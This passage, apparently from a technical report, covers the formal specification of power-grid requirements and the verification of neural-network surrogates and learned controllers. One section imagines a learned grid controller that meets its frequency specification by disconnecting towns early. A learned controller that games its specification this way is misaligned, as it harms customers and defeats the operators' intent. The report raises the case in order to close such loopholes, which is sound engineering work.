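If frequency is inside the band at some moment, that moment itself lies in the 60-second window, so the formula reduces to □[0,T] ◇[0,60] (b ≥ 0). Its score is the smallest value, over all starting times, of the best b in the following 60 seconds. Here is an invented trace, with samples far coarser than a real meter's to keep the arithmetic short:

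| Time (s) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (Hz) | 50.00 | 49.30 | 49.40 | 49.45 | 49.60 | 49.80 | 49.90 |
| b (Hz) | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Best b in the next 60 s | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | | | |

The smallest entry in the last row is 0.10, so the trace passes by 0.10 Hz. If the frequency had reached only 49.48 Hz at 80 seconds, the entry for 20 seconds would be −0.02 and the trace would fail. The score also depends on sampling. If straight lines join the samples, the frequency leaves the band after about 14 seconds, and the score over continuous time drops to about 0.05.

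A designer can use "and" to add a limit on how far the frequency may fall, such as □ (f ≥ 49.2), to the formula. The limit's score here is also 0.10. The combined score is the smaller of the two parts' scores, but if one margin is in hertz and the other in megawatts, which is smaller depends on the choice of units. The designer therefore has to scale the margins first, which requires judging which one matters more.

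Monir and colleagues look for the largest disturbance on a nine-bus test network that keeps the score above a small positive number. Their specification combines formulas for the frequency's rate of change, its lowest point, the level at which it settles and its return to normal. *Provably Correct Controller Synthesis of Switched Stochastic Systems with Metric Temporal Logic* (2021) combines a frequency rule with power limits on nine lines. Because large formulas take more computing time, its method began with fewer line limits and added the limit for the line between buses 2 and 8 after the first solution violated it.

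### Stability

An equilibrium is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if a system that starts close enough also converges to it. Both definitions are exact, but they set no numerical limits, so a grid that takes an hour to stop oscillating can satisfy them.

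Under the British standard's test for simulations, damping is too poor if the swings in a generator's angle or speed still exceed 15% of their initial size after 20 seconds. The standard restates this as a time constant above 12 seconds, but the two versions disagree. Swings that shrink as e^(−t/τ) fall to 15% in 20 seconds when τ = 20 / ln(1/0.15), which is about 10.5 seconds. With τ = 12, about 19% would be left. An oscillation with a time constant of 11 seconds therefore fails the first version and passes the second. Engineers would presumably call it marginal and look more closely, but a verification program needs a single threshold.

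### Security against every listed loss

N-1 security applies the grid's operating limits after each single fault. SONI, the operator of Northern Ireland's grid, requires that no single listed fault cause unacceptable frequency or overloads, or a loss of supply beyond set amounts. The requirement can be written as g(x_c) ≤ 0 for every fault c in a list C, where x_c is the state after fault c and g expresses the limits.

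In a simple example, three buses are joined in a triangle by identical lines, each with a limit of 80 MW. Bus 1 sends 90 MW to bus 3. The power on a line is approximately the difference in voltage angle, θ, between its ends divided by the line's reactance, X. The direct line therefore carries (θ₁ − θ₃)/X. The path through bus 2 has the same total angle difference across two lines, so it carries half as much, (θ₁ − θ₃)/(2X). This puts 60 MW on the direct line and 30 MW on the other path, so every line is within its limit.

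Now suppose the direct line fails. All 90 MW has to go through bus 2, which puts both remaining lines over their 80 MW limit. Losing either of the other two lines instead would put all 90 MW on the direct line and overload it too. The original state was therefore not N-1 secure, even though it met every limit with all lines in service. The largest secure transfer is 80 MW. The intact triangle could carry 120 MW, because the direct line would take two-thirds of that, or 80 MW. The operator can buy the missing 10 MW from a plant at bus 3, probably at a higher price.

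Bell describes lines that can carry more than their continuous rating for 20 minutes. If these lines can carry 90 MW for that long, the operator may instead send the full amount and correct the flow after a fault. The requirement becomes □ (flow > 80 → ◇[0, 20 min] flow ≤ 80), and security now depends on that correction. If a learned controller makes it, the proof must also cover the controller's behaviour after the fault.

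The list of failures that a grid must withstand is a choice. British operators must secure the system against the loss of any single circuit or generating unit, and against faults on double-circuit lines and busbar sections. For the latter faults, the standard allows the loss of up to 1,500 MW of supply capacity. The standard also states that worse events can happen. Securing the system against every pair of losses would cost much more and require many more checks, since a grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single losses and 499,500 pairs.

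### Bounds on probability

Some requirements allow a bad outcome as long as it is rare. A rule for reserve R might be P(D > R) ≤ p, where D is the unexpected shortfall in the next hour. Continental Europe has a target of at most 15,000 minutes a year with frequency outside its standard range. ENTSO-E's *LFC Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 13,922 minutes for 2025.

These statements are exact once someone specifies a probability distribution, but there is little data on large losses. Bell notes that near-simultaneous failures of two plants are too rare for anyone to be confident of their probability. Multiplying the separate probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. If each of two plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tripping in a given hour, the product is 1 in 1,000,000. But if one in ten trips at the first plant also brings down the second, perhaps because lightning disturbed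 both, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 10,000. The fault rate of an overhead line can also be 1,000 or even 10,000 times higher in bad weather than in normal weather, so a bound that holds over a year may be badly wrong on a stormy afternoon.

### Balancing, task by task

How much of a task these forms can capture varies widely.

| Task | What an exact statement can cover | What it leaves out | How much |
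|---|---|---|---|
| Primary response | Power as a function of frequency; delivery within 10 seconds, held for 20; limits on battery charge | Interaction with thousands of other units | Nearly all |
| Generation control | Area control error back near zero by a deadline; each plant's ramp limits | How much wear on plants a smaller error is worth | Most |
| Redispatch | The OPF constraints, the N-1 list, the cost | Faults missing from the list; costs missing from the prices | Most |
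| Switching | Limits before and after each step; routine voltage steps within 3%; no customer cut off | Keeping options open for later | Most, though there are many combinations to check |
| Reserve setting | Cover for the largest listed loss; a probability bound, given a distribution | The odds of rare joint failures; how much risk to accept | Part |
| Restoration after a blackout | Voltage and frequency limits at each step; deadlines for reconnecting demand | Which equipment survived; whom to reconnect first | Little in advance |

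The requirements for primary response are easy to state exactly because a unit that provides it has a few measured inputs, one output and a deadline in seconds. Monir and colleagues give the British figures in the first row. Restoration is much harder to specify because nobody knows beforehand what condition the grid will be in. An engineer can state the limits each step must respect, but the plan depends on damage reports that arrive by telephone.

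The fastest grid tasks leave no time for a person to approve an action, and they are also the easiest to specify. This strengthens the case for verified learned controllers, though less than it might, because a correct statement about one battery doesn't cover how the whole grid behaves. In 2019, for example, the voltage controller at the Hornsea wind farm became unstable through its interaction with the surrounding network.

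The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British body that funds the Safeguarded AI programme, listed real-time dispatch and stabilising grid phase as possible applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, asked for problems that are "known in principle", meaning they are difficult because they have many moving parts, not because the science is unsolved. Grid balancing fits that description well. In the first phase, teams were to write specifications by hand or find existing ones, which ARIA planned to use as test problems for the whole programme. Tools to help write specifications were to come only in the second phase.

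### What resists exact statement

Operators sometimes have to break the rules to protect the system. The British standard allows NESO, after consulting the companies affected, to give contrary instructions "to preserve overall system integrity". A minister can also issue a national-security direction that suspends NESO's duties under the standard wherever the two conflict. A formula can include the condition "unless an override is in force", but a person has to supply the override as an input, because nobody has a list of measurements that a controller could use to determine when an emergency is unusual enough to justify one.

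Fairness in disconnecting customers is difficult for a different reason, since it has too many exact definitions. In a long shortage, operators may have to disconnect areas in turn. DESNZ's *ESEC guidance* (2026), the British energy department's document on supply emergencies, describes a rotation protocol that industry and government drew up together, and says that prolonged shortfalls could lead operators to ask the government to use its emergency powers. "No two areas may differ by more than three hours of disconnection" is a valid specification. Others could count lost energy instead of hours, or spare areas with many electrically heated homes in January. Each would produce a different rota, and there is no purely logical basis for choosing between them.

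Weighing the cost of a precaution against risk requires a price for lost supply. Bell gives the engineer's definition of risk as probability times impact, summed over all possible disturbances. Suppose an event has a 1% chance per year and would cut off 1,000 MWh. At two invented prices, £6,000 and £20,000 per MWh, the expected loss is £60,000 or £200,000 a year. A precaution that costs £100,000 is worth buying only at the higher price. Bell doubts that anyone can be confident of the true price, because it depends on what people are using the electricity for and how long they go without.

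NESO's inertia rule has the same difficulty, even though its number is exact. The *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) assesses a minimum of 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds of stored energy, down from 120. A controller could easily check that figure, but the justification for it is less exact. NESO argues that the change would not "materially" increase the remaining risk and proposes 200 MW of extra fast reserve alongside it. Ofgem asked for more information in December 2025. According to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR)* page, the operator sent a supplement in March 2026 and was then waiting for a decision.

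Experts may agree on an exact criterion and still not accept its answer. NESO uses "least-worst regret" to decide how much generating capacity Britain should contract for. For each possible amount, it works out how much more that amount would cost in each scenario than the best choice for that scenario, then picks the amount whose largest extra cost is smallest. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which reviews the calculation, supported adding a risk premium to the result for the second year running, a practice it called "ad hoc". The formula evidently left out something the experts cared about.

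Rules can also conflict. Bell asks whether the paragraph that refers frequency limits to the risk report adds to the standard's general rules on frequency or replaces them. The May 2026 version still contains both, though it resolves a conflict explicitly elsewhere. After most listed faults, voltage at customers' substations may drop by no more than 6%, but for sites with less than 1,500 MW of demand in total, the limit becomes 12% if the only way to meet 6% is to disconnect load. This exception ranks supply above voltage quality, and a specification can express that ranking directly. When no ranking is given, synthesis methods, which try to construct a controller from the rules, can sometimes reveal the conflict by showing that no controller satisfies them all.

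A consistent set of rules guarantees little if it rests on assumptions that often fail. The 2025 risk report recommends securing the system against the loss of any single unit but spending nothing extra to cover certain combined events. In Bell's reading, anyone assessing compliance would have to assume that one type of protection relay never disconnects small generators and that every large plant rides through voltage dips as required. Both assumptions have failed in practice. NESO's staff told him that the reserve they carry would cover most of the combined events anyway, but a proof that starts from these assumptions would not show that.

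### Specifications met in unwanted ways

Suppose a designer gives a learned controller a large battery and control of the breakers that supply some towns, and specifies only that frequency stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. If a 500 MW plant trips, disconnecting 500 MW of customers restores the balance just as adding 500 MW of generation would, because frequency depends only on the difference between generation and demand. The controller cuts off the towns, frequency barely changes, and the controller meets the specification with an excellent score. If training rewards that score, the controller may learn to disconnect people early, since that keeps the lowest frequency higher.

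The rules should not forbid load shedding altogether, because it is the last defence against collapse. Britain's automatic scheme has eight stages, the first at 48.8 Hz. So the designer permits shedding only at or below 48.8 Hz and, to tolerate brief dips, replaces the strict band with the 60-second recovery rule. The controller can satisfy both rules and still save its battery by letting the frequency fall to 48.8 Hz, cutting off the towns and returning to the band within a minute. Requiring frequency to stay above 49.2 Hz after every listed loss prevents this, because the controller would break that rule before reaching the level at which shedding is permitted.

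The British standard distinguishes demand reductions by purpose. It accepts them as a short-term way to relieve overloaded equipment after a fault, but not as a substitute for reserve. The same breaker opens in both cases, so a formula over breaker positions and line flows cannot distinguish them unless it also includes the controller's reason for acting.

Shedding load can make a shortage worse. A feeder with 100 MW of demand may also have rooftop solar producing 120 MW at midday, so disconnecting it then removes a net 20 MW of supply. Bell raises this concern about the present scheme, whose relays would disconnect a large amount of small-scale generation along with the customers. Disconnecting the feeder in this example would still count as a success under a specification that measures only the megawatts of demand disconnected.

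Other loopholes come from the wording of a formula. The 60-second rule above is satisfied even if frequency stays below 49.5 Hz except for an instant once a minute when it touches that value. Keeping the "if frequency leaves the band" condition but changing the ending to ◇[0,60] □[0,300] b ≥ 0 requires frequency to return within 60 seconds and stay in the band for five minutes. One of Monir and colleagues' formulas limits the rate of change by requiring that the increase from one sample to the next be at most r. When frequency falls after a loss of generation, the increase is negative, so any fall, however steep, satisfies the formula for positive r. Limiting the fall requires a separate inequality.

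Requirements on totals and averages can also be met in very different ways. A grid could use up Europe's 15,000 minutes in one stretch of more than ten days and still meet the target. When an OPF surrogate predicts voltages, its errors appear as a mismatch between customers' actual demand and the demand those voltages would serve. Giraud and colleagues accept a system-wide imbalance of up to 1%, but they warn that positive and negative errors at different buses can cancel in that total, and they also report the average error per bus. The location of a mismatch matters because a generator at the same bus can absorb it by changing its output, while a mismatch at a bus with only customers may lead to load shedding.

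Before anyone attempts a proof, designers can look for such loopholes by having an optimiser find the cheapest behaviour that satisfies the formula and showing it to the grid's operators. The operators will often immediately recognise unacceptable behaviour that they hadn't thought to rule out.

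## Proving limits on a neural network's output

An OPF surrogate is the easiest kind of learned system to verify, because each of its answers stands alone. It takes the demand at every bus and returns generator settings or bus voltages. To check it against a limit, a verifier needs only the trained weights, the limit and the range of demand that the network may meet. Researchers usually make that range a box, in which every demand varies independently between two values, such as 60% and 100% of its nominal level. For a quantity c with an upper limit c_max, the worst-case violation over a box X is

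ν = max over x in X of max(0, c(x) − c_max)

and a lower limit works the same way. If ν is zero, the limit holds for every demand in the box.

Sampling cannot prove a limit on how badly a network's output might violate a grid constraint. One standard test grid has 57 buses and 42 loads. Testing every combination of lowest and highest active demand at those loads would take 2⁴² runs, more than 4 trillion, and the worst case may lie somewhere between those extremes. The worst violation found by sampling is only a lower bound on ν, the largest violation possible. A proof gives an upper bound, and the gap between the two can be very wide.

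### Encoding a network exactly

Most of these surrogates consist of weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with two such units is enough to show how the methods work. Its input d lies between 0 and 2, its output is

y = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1)

and the limit to prove is y ≤ 1.2. Up to d = 1, the term ReLU(d − 1) is zero and y equals d. Beyond that point both terms rise together and y stays at 1. The limit therefore holds, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works for hundreds of units, where nobody can draw the graph.

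One procedure turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole values. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Call the unit's output h, and add a switch b that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

The four inequalities describe the unit exactly. If b = 1, the conditions h ≥ z and h ≤ z force h to equal z, and h ≥ 0 then rules out negative inputs. If b = 0, the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0 force h to be zero, and h ≥ z then rules out positive inputs.

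In the example, d is never negative, so ReLU(d) equals d and needs no switch. The other unit has z = d − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, so it needs the switch b. Setting b = 0 restricts the demand d to at most 1, where y = d, and setting b = 1 restricts it to at least 1, where y = 1. A solver that maximises y returns exactly 1.

Each unit whose input can have either sign needs a binary switch b, so 225 such units have 2²²⁵ combinations of settings. Solvers avoid trying them all by first letting b take fractional values. This makes the problem easier to solve and gives an answer at least as high as the true maximum. Solvers can therefore discard any group of combinations for which this answer is no higher than a value already found. Loose values for l and u, the lower and upper bounds on each unit's input, make the overestimate larger, so solvers discard fewer groups and the search takes longer.

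In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues used mixed-integer programs to obtain the first provable worst-case guarantees for neural networks that approximate optimal power flow, on test systems with up to 300 buses. They computed the largest violation of a limit, the largest distance between a predicted and an optimal setting, and the largest excess cost. Some guaranteed worst cases were about ten times as large as the worst that sampling had found. They also lay on the boundary of the training range, so the researchers trained networks on a wider range of demand than the one they verified, and the worst cases shrank.

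In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) reduced worst-case violations by including the grid's equations in training. They used DC optimal power flow, which replaces the AC equations with linear ones that suit a mixed-integer solver.

The full AC equations contain products of voltages, which make the program a mixed-integer quadratic one that is often intractable. According to *Performance Verification of Machine Learning Models*, the Vermont grant proposal, even small AC verification problems on a 39-bus grid could take up to five hours, and no published method had handled grids much larger than 1,000 buses. Some researchers put the exact solver inside the training loop so that the network could learn from its worst cases. Giraud and colleagues explain that this required several networks and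 a computationally demanding optimisation at every training step.

### Bounds that are quick but loose

Interval propagation is faster than exact methods but less precise. It computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. In the example, ReLU(d) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(d − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.2. The upper bound of 2 combines the largest value of ReLU(d), which occurs at d = 2, with the smallest value of ReLU(d − 1), which occurs only when d is at most 1, so no single demand can produce it.

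Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error because it keeps every bound as an expression in the inputs. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that most power-grid work now uses, is built on it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the method, which for an upper bound goes like this:

1. For each unit, find a lowest input l and a highest input u.
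2. Enclose the unit between two straight lines. If l ≥ 0, both lines are z itself, and if u ≤ 0, both are zero. If the input can have either sign, the upper line is u·(z − l)/(u − l) and the lower line is α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. Work backwards from the output. Replace a unit by its upper line where it enters with a positive weight, and by its lower line where the weight is negative.
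4. At the inputs, a single linear expression remains. To find its largest value over the box, set each input to its highest value if its coefficient is positive and to its lowest if it is negative.

In the example, ReLU(d − 1) enters with a negative weight, so its lower line replaces it:

y ≤ d − α·(d − 1)

With α = 0, the right-hand side is d, which can reach 2, so the bound is no better than the one from intervals. With α = 1, it is 1 for every d, which proves the limit. The "α" in the verifier's name refers to a search for good slopes, which uses the same gradient method as training. For the lower end of the range, the upper line of the same unit is d/2, so y ≥ d − d/2, which is never negative.

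The right slope happens to make this bound exact. In a larger network, every unit that can change sign adds some slack, and usually no choice of slopes removes all of it. But each backward pass takes only about as much computation as one gradient calculation in training.

The same idea covers the products in the AC equations. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)·(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

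x·y ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

The right-hand side is linear in x and y. Three similar inequalities, using the other corners of the ranges, complete the McCormick envelope. The envelope gets tighter as the ranges of x and y narrow.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to show whether the limit holds, the verifier divides the problem and bounds each part separately. Suppose it had kept α = 0 in the example, leaving an upper bound of 2. It then splits the range at d = 1. In the lower half, d − 1 is never positive, so ReLU(d − 1) is zero and y = d, which runs from 0 to 1. In the upper half, neither unit's input is negative, so y = d − (d − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1, which is within the limit of 1.2.

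The split works so well because each unit has a fixed sign in each half, which leaves nothing to approximate. It helps interval bounds less, and in the upper half they still range from 0 to 2 because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, ignoring that both contain the same d. Proving the limit there with intervals would require further splitting, into pieces no wider than 0.2.

α,β-CROWN typically starts by searching for a counterexample, since one bad demand settles the question at once. If it finds none, it runs a single pass of linear bounds, and if that is inconclusive it starts to split. It can cut the box along its longest side, or along the input whose coefficient times width is largest. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at the same time. With many inputs this is still not enough, because halving each of the 84 active and reactive demands on the 57-bus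 grid just once would produce 2⁸⁴ boxes. The verifier can instead split on the sign of a unit's input, as a mixed-integer solver does with its switches.

The search ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, "unknown". Given unlimited time, branch and bound would settle nearly every case. In practice, "unknown" is common, and it means the limit may or may not hold.

### Putting the bounds into training

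Giraud and colleagues (October 2025, since revised) used these low-compute bounds both to train surrogates and to check them. They compared two designs on test systems with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. The *power network* predicts the active power and voltage of each generator, and a conventional power-flow program then computes the rest of the grid's state. The *voltage network* predicts the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra then gives the currents, line flows and generator outputs.

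The choice of design determines what can be proved. Bound propagation cannot pass through a power-flow program, which repeats a calculation until it converges. Giraud and colleagues could therefore bound only the generator settings that the power network itself produces. For the voltage network, they could also bound reactive power, line flows and the voltages at buses without generators.

All the networks have three hidden layers, with 75 to 250 units each. For each system, the researchers generated 55,000 patterns of demand between 60% and 100% of nominal and kept 5,000 of them for testing. They trained every network twice. The ordinary version learned from solved examples, with a penalty for breaking limits on those examples. The bound-trained version had an extra term in its loss, which is the quantity that training reduces:

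loss = ordinary loss + Λ · (average ceiling on the violations)

Here Λ is a weight, and linear bound propagation computes each ceiling over the whole box. The ceiling varies smoothly enough with the network's weights that training can reduce it like any other part of the loss. This also acts on demands that no example contains, unlike penalising violations on examples.

The order of training matters. For the first 50 passes through the data, the voltage network learned only from the ordinary loss. The researchers then added the ceilings on voltages and currents, but added those on generator output only after pass 300. By then, voltages and currents had narrower ranges, which made the McCormick envelopes tighter. After 500 of the 1,000 passes, the researchers also set half of the weights to zero, which makes a network easier to bound.

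The extra term cost little for the power networks. The largest voltage network took 28.3 hours to train instead of 19.9.

### How far the worst cases fell

After training, Giraud and colleagues ran the full verifier, with branch and bound. It checks whether a violation ever exceeds a given value, such as 0.5, so they searched for the worst case by repeatedly halving an interval. A proof that no violation exceeds the value lowers the top of the interval, and a counterexample raises the bottom. A timeout also raises the bottom, even though the verifier has not found a violation that large. The final number is therefore an upper bound, and the true worst case may be much smaller. The searches had a limit of 100 seconds for the two smaller systems and 300 seconds for the larger ones.

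The table gives the ceilings for the ordinary network and then for the bound-trained one. The figures are in per unit, that is, multiples of a reference value.

| System | Voltage network: generator active power | Generator reactive power | Line flow | Bus voltage | Power network: generator active power | Generator voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 2.37 → 1.31 | 1.09 → 0.02 |
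| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 6.06 → 1.14 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 29.73 → 16.50 | 2.33 → 0.10 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 3,559 → 6.72 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.86 → 4.11 | 2.83 → 0.09 |

Two of the ceilings fell to zero, and the rest fell by factors of 1.8 to about 820. The smallest improvements were in the active power violations of the power network. Giraud and colleagues write that these violations fell by at least 55%, but by their own figures they fell by about 45% for the 57-bus and 300-bus systems, leaving about 55%.

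Giraud and colleagues also write in their abstract that they "successfully verify all operational constraints" of large surrogates. They proved an upper bound on the violation of each type of limit they checked, not that the networks obey every limit. Only two of these bounds are zero, those for line flows in the 57-bus voltage network and generator voltages in the 118-bus power network. The others allow violations, often large ones. If the reference power is 100 MW, as is usual for these test systems, a violation of 4.66 per unit is 466 MW at a single generator. A voltage violation of 0.35 per unit exceeds the limit by 35% of nominal, on equipment that normally has to stay within 5 or 10% of nominal. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this figure may have to be reduced before operators could use such a network widely.

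The ceilings also do not cover power balance. The researchers measured the voltage networks' mismatch with real demand only on test samples. On the 793-bus system, bound training lowered the average match at individual loads from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The system-wide imbalance was 1.3% for active power and 2.5% for reactive power, both above the researchers' 1% limit.

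The largest reductions partly reflect how loose the starting ceilings were. With the same reference power, a ceiling of 3,820 per unit would be 382,000 MW, almost 29 times the total demand of the 793-bus system and far more than any generator could produce. Ordinary training had left the network so hard to bound that the search stopped long before it reached a meaningful ceiling. Giraud and colleagues say verifying those limits is impractical without bound training.

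In the test samples, the worst active-power violation found in the 793-bus voltage network was 0.75 per unit with ordinary training and 0.76 with bound training. On the 57-bus system, it rose from 0.10 to 0.30. For generator output and voltage, every violation found in an ordinary voltage network is smaller than the ceiling for its bound-trained counterpart, so the published figures are compatible with true worst cases that barely changed. Bound training is still useful, because an operator can plan around a ceiling of 466 MW and not one of 382,000 MW. But the lower ceilings are stronger evidence that the networks became easier to verify than that they became safer.

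When Giraud and colleagues shrank the box of demands towards a single point, nearly all the ceilings for the power networks went to zero, and at most 5% of the original violation remained. The ceilings for the voltage networks stayed large even in very small boxes, which the researchers attribute to loose bounds on the nonlinear equations. In the 118-bus voltage network, more than 70% of the generator limits had ceilings below 0.5% of the unit's capacity, but one unit's ceiling was 10.83%. The training term rewards a low average, so a few ceilings can stay high.

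The box itself makes the results somewhat pessimistic, because the worst case may lie at a demand pattern that never occurs. Demands in neighbouring towns tend to rise and fall together, and the training data include such correlations by design, but the box also contains patterns in which one town is at 60% and the next at 100%.

### Repairing an answer after the fact

An operator can correct each of a network's outputs before using it, instead of proving that the outputs will stay within their limits. The simplest correction is to clamp a generator's setting to its limit. Giraud and colleagues consider the remaining generator violations tolerable because operators can control generator settings directly. Line flows and most voltages result from those settings, so operators cannot clamp them.

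Clamping one generator shifts the problem to the others. Suppose two generators with limits of 100 MW each serve a demand of 150 MW, and the network assigns them 110 and 40. Clamping gives 100 and 40, which is 10 MW short. Projection instead looks for the nearest answer that satisfies all the constraints at once:

minimise ‖y − f(x)‖² subject to the limits and the power balance

where f(x) is the network's answer. Here it gives 100 and 50. With linear constraints, projection is a routine calculation. With the AC equations it is a non-convex problem much like the OPF that the surrogate was meant to avoid, and a solver may fail to find a valid point in time.

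A power-flow solve only partly corrects a network's output. If it converges, power balance holds exactly, but the resulting flows can still exceed line limits. On test samples, the power networks' line-flow violations reached 1.77 per unit on the 300-bus system and about 0.5 per unit on the 793-bus system. The solve also slows the surrogate down. Power networks were 40 to 140 times as fast as the conventional OPF solver, while voltage networks, which skip the solve, were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast.

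For a single redispatch decision, where the operator has minutes, a 40-fold speedup with a checked answer is probably more useful than a 60,000-fold speedup without one. An even more cautious operator can give the network's answer to the conventional solver as a starting point. A bad prediction then slows the solver, but the solver's own checks still apply. Advance proof matters more when there is no time for a repair, or when a study covers too many cases to repair each one. With a proven ceiling, the operator also knows the largest repair that could be needed and how much spare capacity to keep for it.

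### The power-flow benchmark

Verification tools compete every year on a common set of benchmarks. One of these, ml4acopf, comes from power systems and was supplied by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each of its nine networks combines an OPF surrogate with extra layers that calculate how far the surrogate's answer violates the limits on generators, voltages, line flows or power balance. In each of the 69 problems, demand varies around a pattern with a known valid solution, and the tool must determine whether the violation can exceed a set tolerance.

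In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe, the competition had an extended track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for, and ml4acopf was in it. By 2026 it had moved to the regular track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the tools that solved any of its problems:

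| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 52 |
| n2v | 13 | 3 | 53 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 3 | 66 |

The time limits averaged ten minutes per problem. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, uses the same library of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but never splits. It proved 17 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 62, so most of α,β-CROWN's proofs needed more than a single pass of bounds.

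The competition score of 68 out of 69 and the violations that Giraud and colleagues could not rule out come from different tasks. The benchmark's designers chose each tolerance and range of demand so that a simple search would not easily find a violation, and "proved" means that any violation stays within that tolerance, which can be greater than zero. Giraud and colleagues looked for the worst case over every demand from 60% to 100% of nominal. The competition shows that current tools can handle the AC equations, but not that surrogates meet grid limits over a full operating range.

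These results also depend on the verifiers being correct. Across the regular track, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, none of them on the power-flow problems. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, had no such errors and came second overall. The organisers did not require a checkable certificate with each proof in 2026, but they hope to eventually.

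### One decision at a time

All of these results apply to a single output from a network with fixed weights, for a grid with a fixed arrangement of lines and switches. Consecutive outputs can each satisfy every limit and still be unusable together. Suppose a plant can produce between 0 and 400 MW and can change its production by at most 50 MW in five minutes. A surrogate may assign it 120 MW now and 300 MW five minutes later. Both settings are within the plant's range, but the plant cannot increase its production by 180 MW in that time.

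Giraud and colleagues list such ramping limits as future work. A verifier could treat two copies of the network as one larger network, with one demand pattern for each copy and a bound on how much the two patterns differ. The competition's new specification format was designed partly for properties that involve several uses of the same network. The verification problem would have twice as many inputs and units and would cover only two steps.

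Even then, the proof would take the second demand as given. That is reasonable for redispatch, because customers' demand hardly depends on which plants run. But a controller that responds to frequency or voltage affects its own next measurement, so choosing the box of inputs for its later decisions requires first working out how the grid reacts to its earlier ones.

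## Proving that a learned controller keeps the grid stable

A controller can make a reasonable decision every second and still push the grid out of its limits. Suppose a controller measures the frequency deviation x once a second and changes a battery's output so that the frequency shifts by −k·x before the next measurement. The deviation then follows

x_next = (1 − k)·x

With k = 2.2, a deviation of 0.10 Hz becomes −0.12 Hz, then 0.144, then −0.173. Each order pushes the frequency in the right direction and may be well within the battery's power limit, so checking each output separately would reveal no fault. But every correction overshoots, and after nine steps the frequency is more than 0.5 Hz from nominal. The deviation shrinks to zero only if k is between 0 and 2. Since k measures how far the frequency moves, it depends on the grid as well as the controller, so a proof of stability has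 to cover the whole closed loop.

### Three kinds of certificate

Three mathematical objects can certify a closed loop, each for a different property. In their definitions, x is the state of the grid, F(x) is the rate at which that state changes while the controller runs, and x* is the equilibrium.

- A *Lyapunov function* V shows that the system returns to equilibrium. It is zero at x*, positive everywhere else in some region, and falls along every trajectory there, so that dV/dt = ∇V(x)·F(x) < 0 except at x*. The region must also be one that trajectories cannot leave.
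- A *barrier function* h shows that the system never enters a forbidden state. It is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and wherever h ≥ 0 it satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α·h for some α > 0. Then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so a system that starts with h above zero never reaches zero.
- The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the system can be in at that time, given a set of starting states and a set of possible disturbances. It shows whether the system meets a deadline.

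As an example of all three, suppose a frequency deviation x obeys dx/dt = −0.5·x + w, where w is a disturbance of at most 0.1 Hz per second in either direction. Without the disturbance, V = x² falls at the rate x², so the deviation decays to zero. With the disturbance, a deviation that starts inside the ±0.5 Hz band stays inside it, because h = 0.25 − x² is a barrier function. For α = 1, dh/dt + h is at least 0.25 − 0.2·|x|, which is positive throughout the band. If the deviation starts within 0.1 Hz of zero, then after t seconds it is within 0.2 − 0.1·e^(−0.5t) Hz, which is 0.163 Hz after two seconds.

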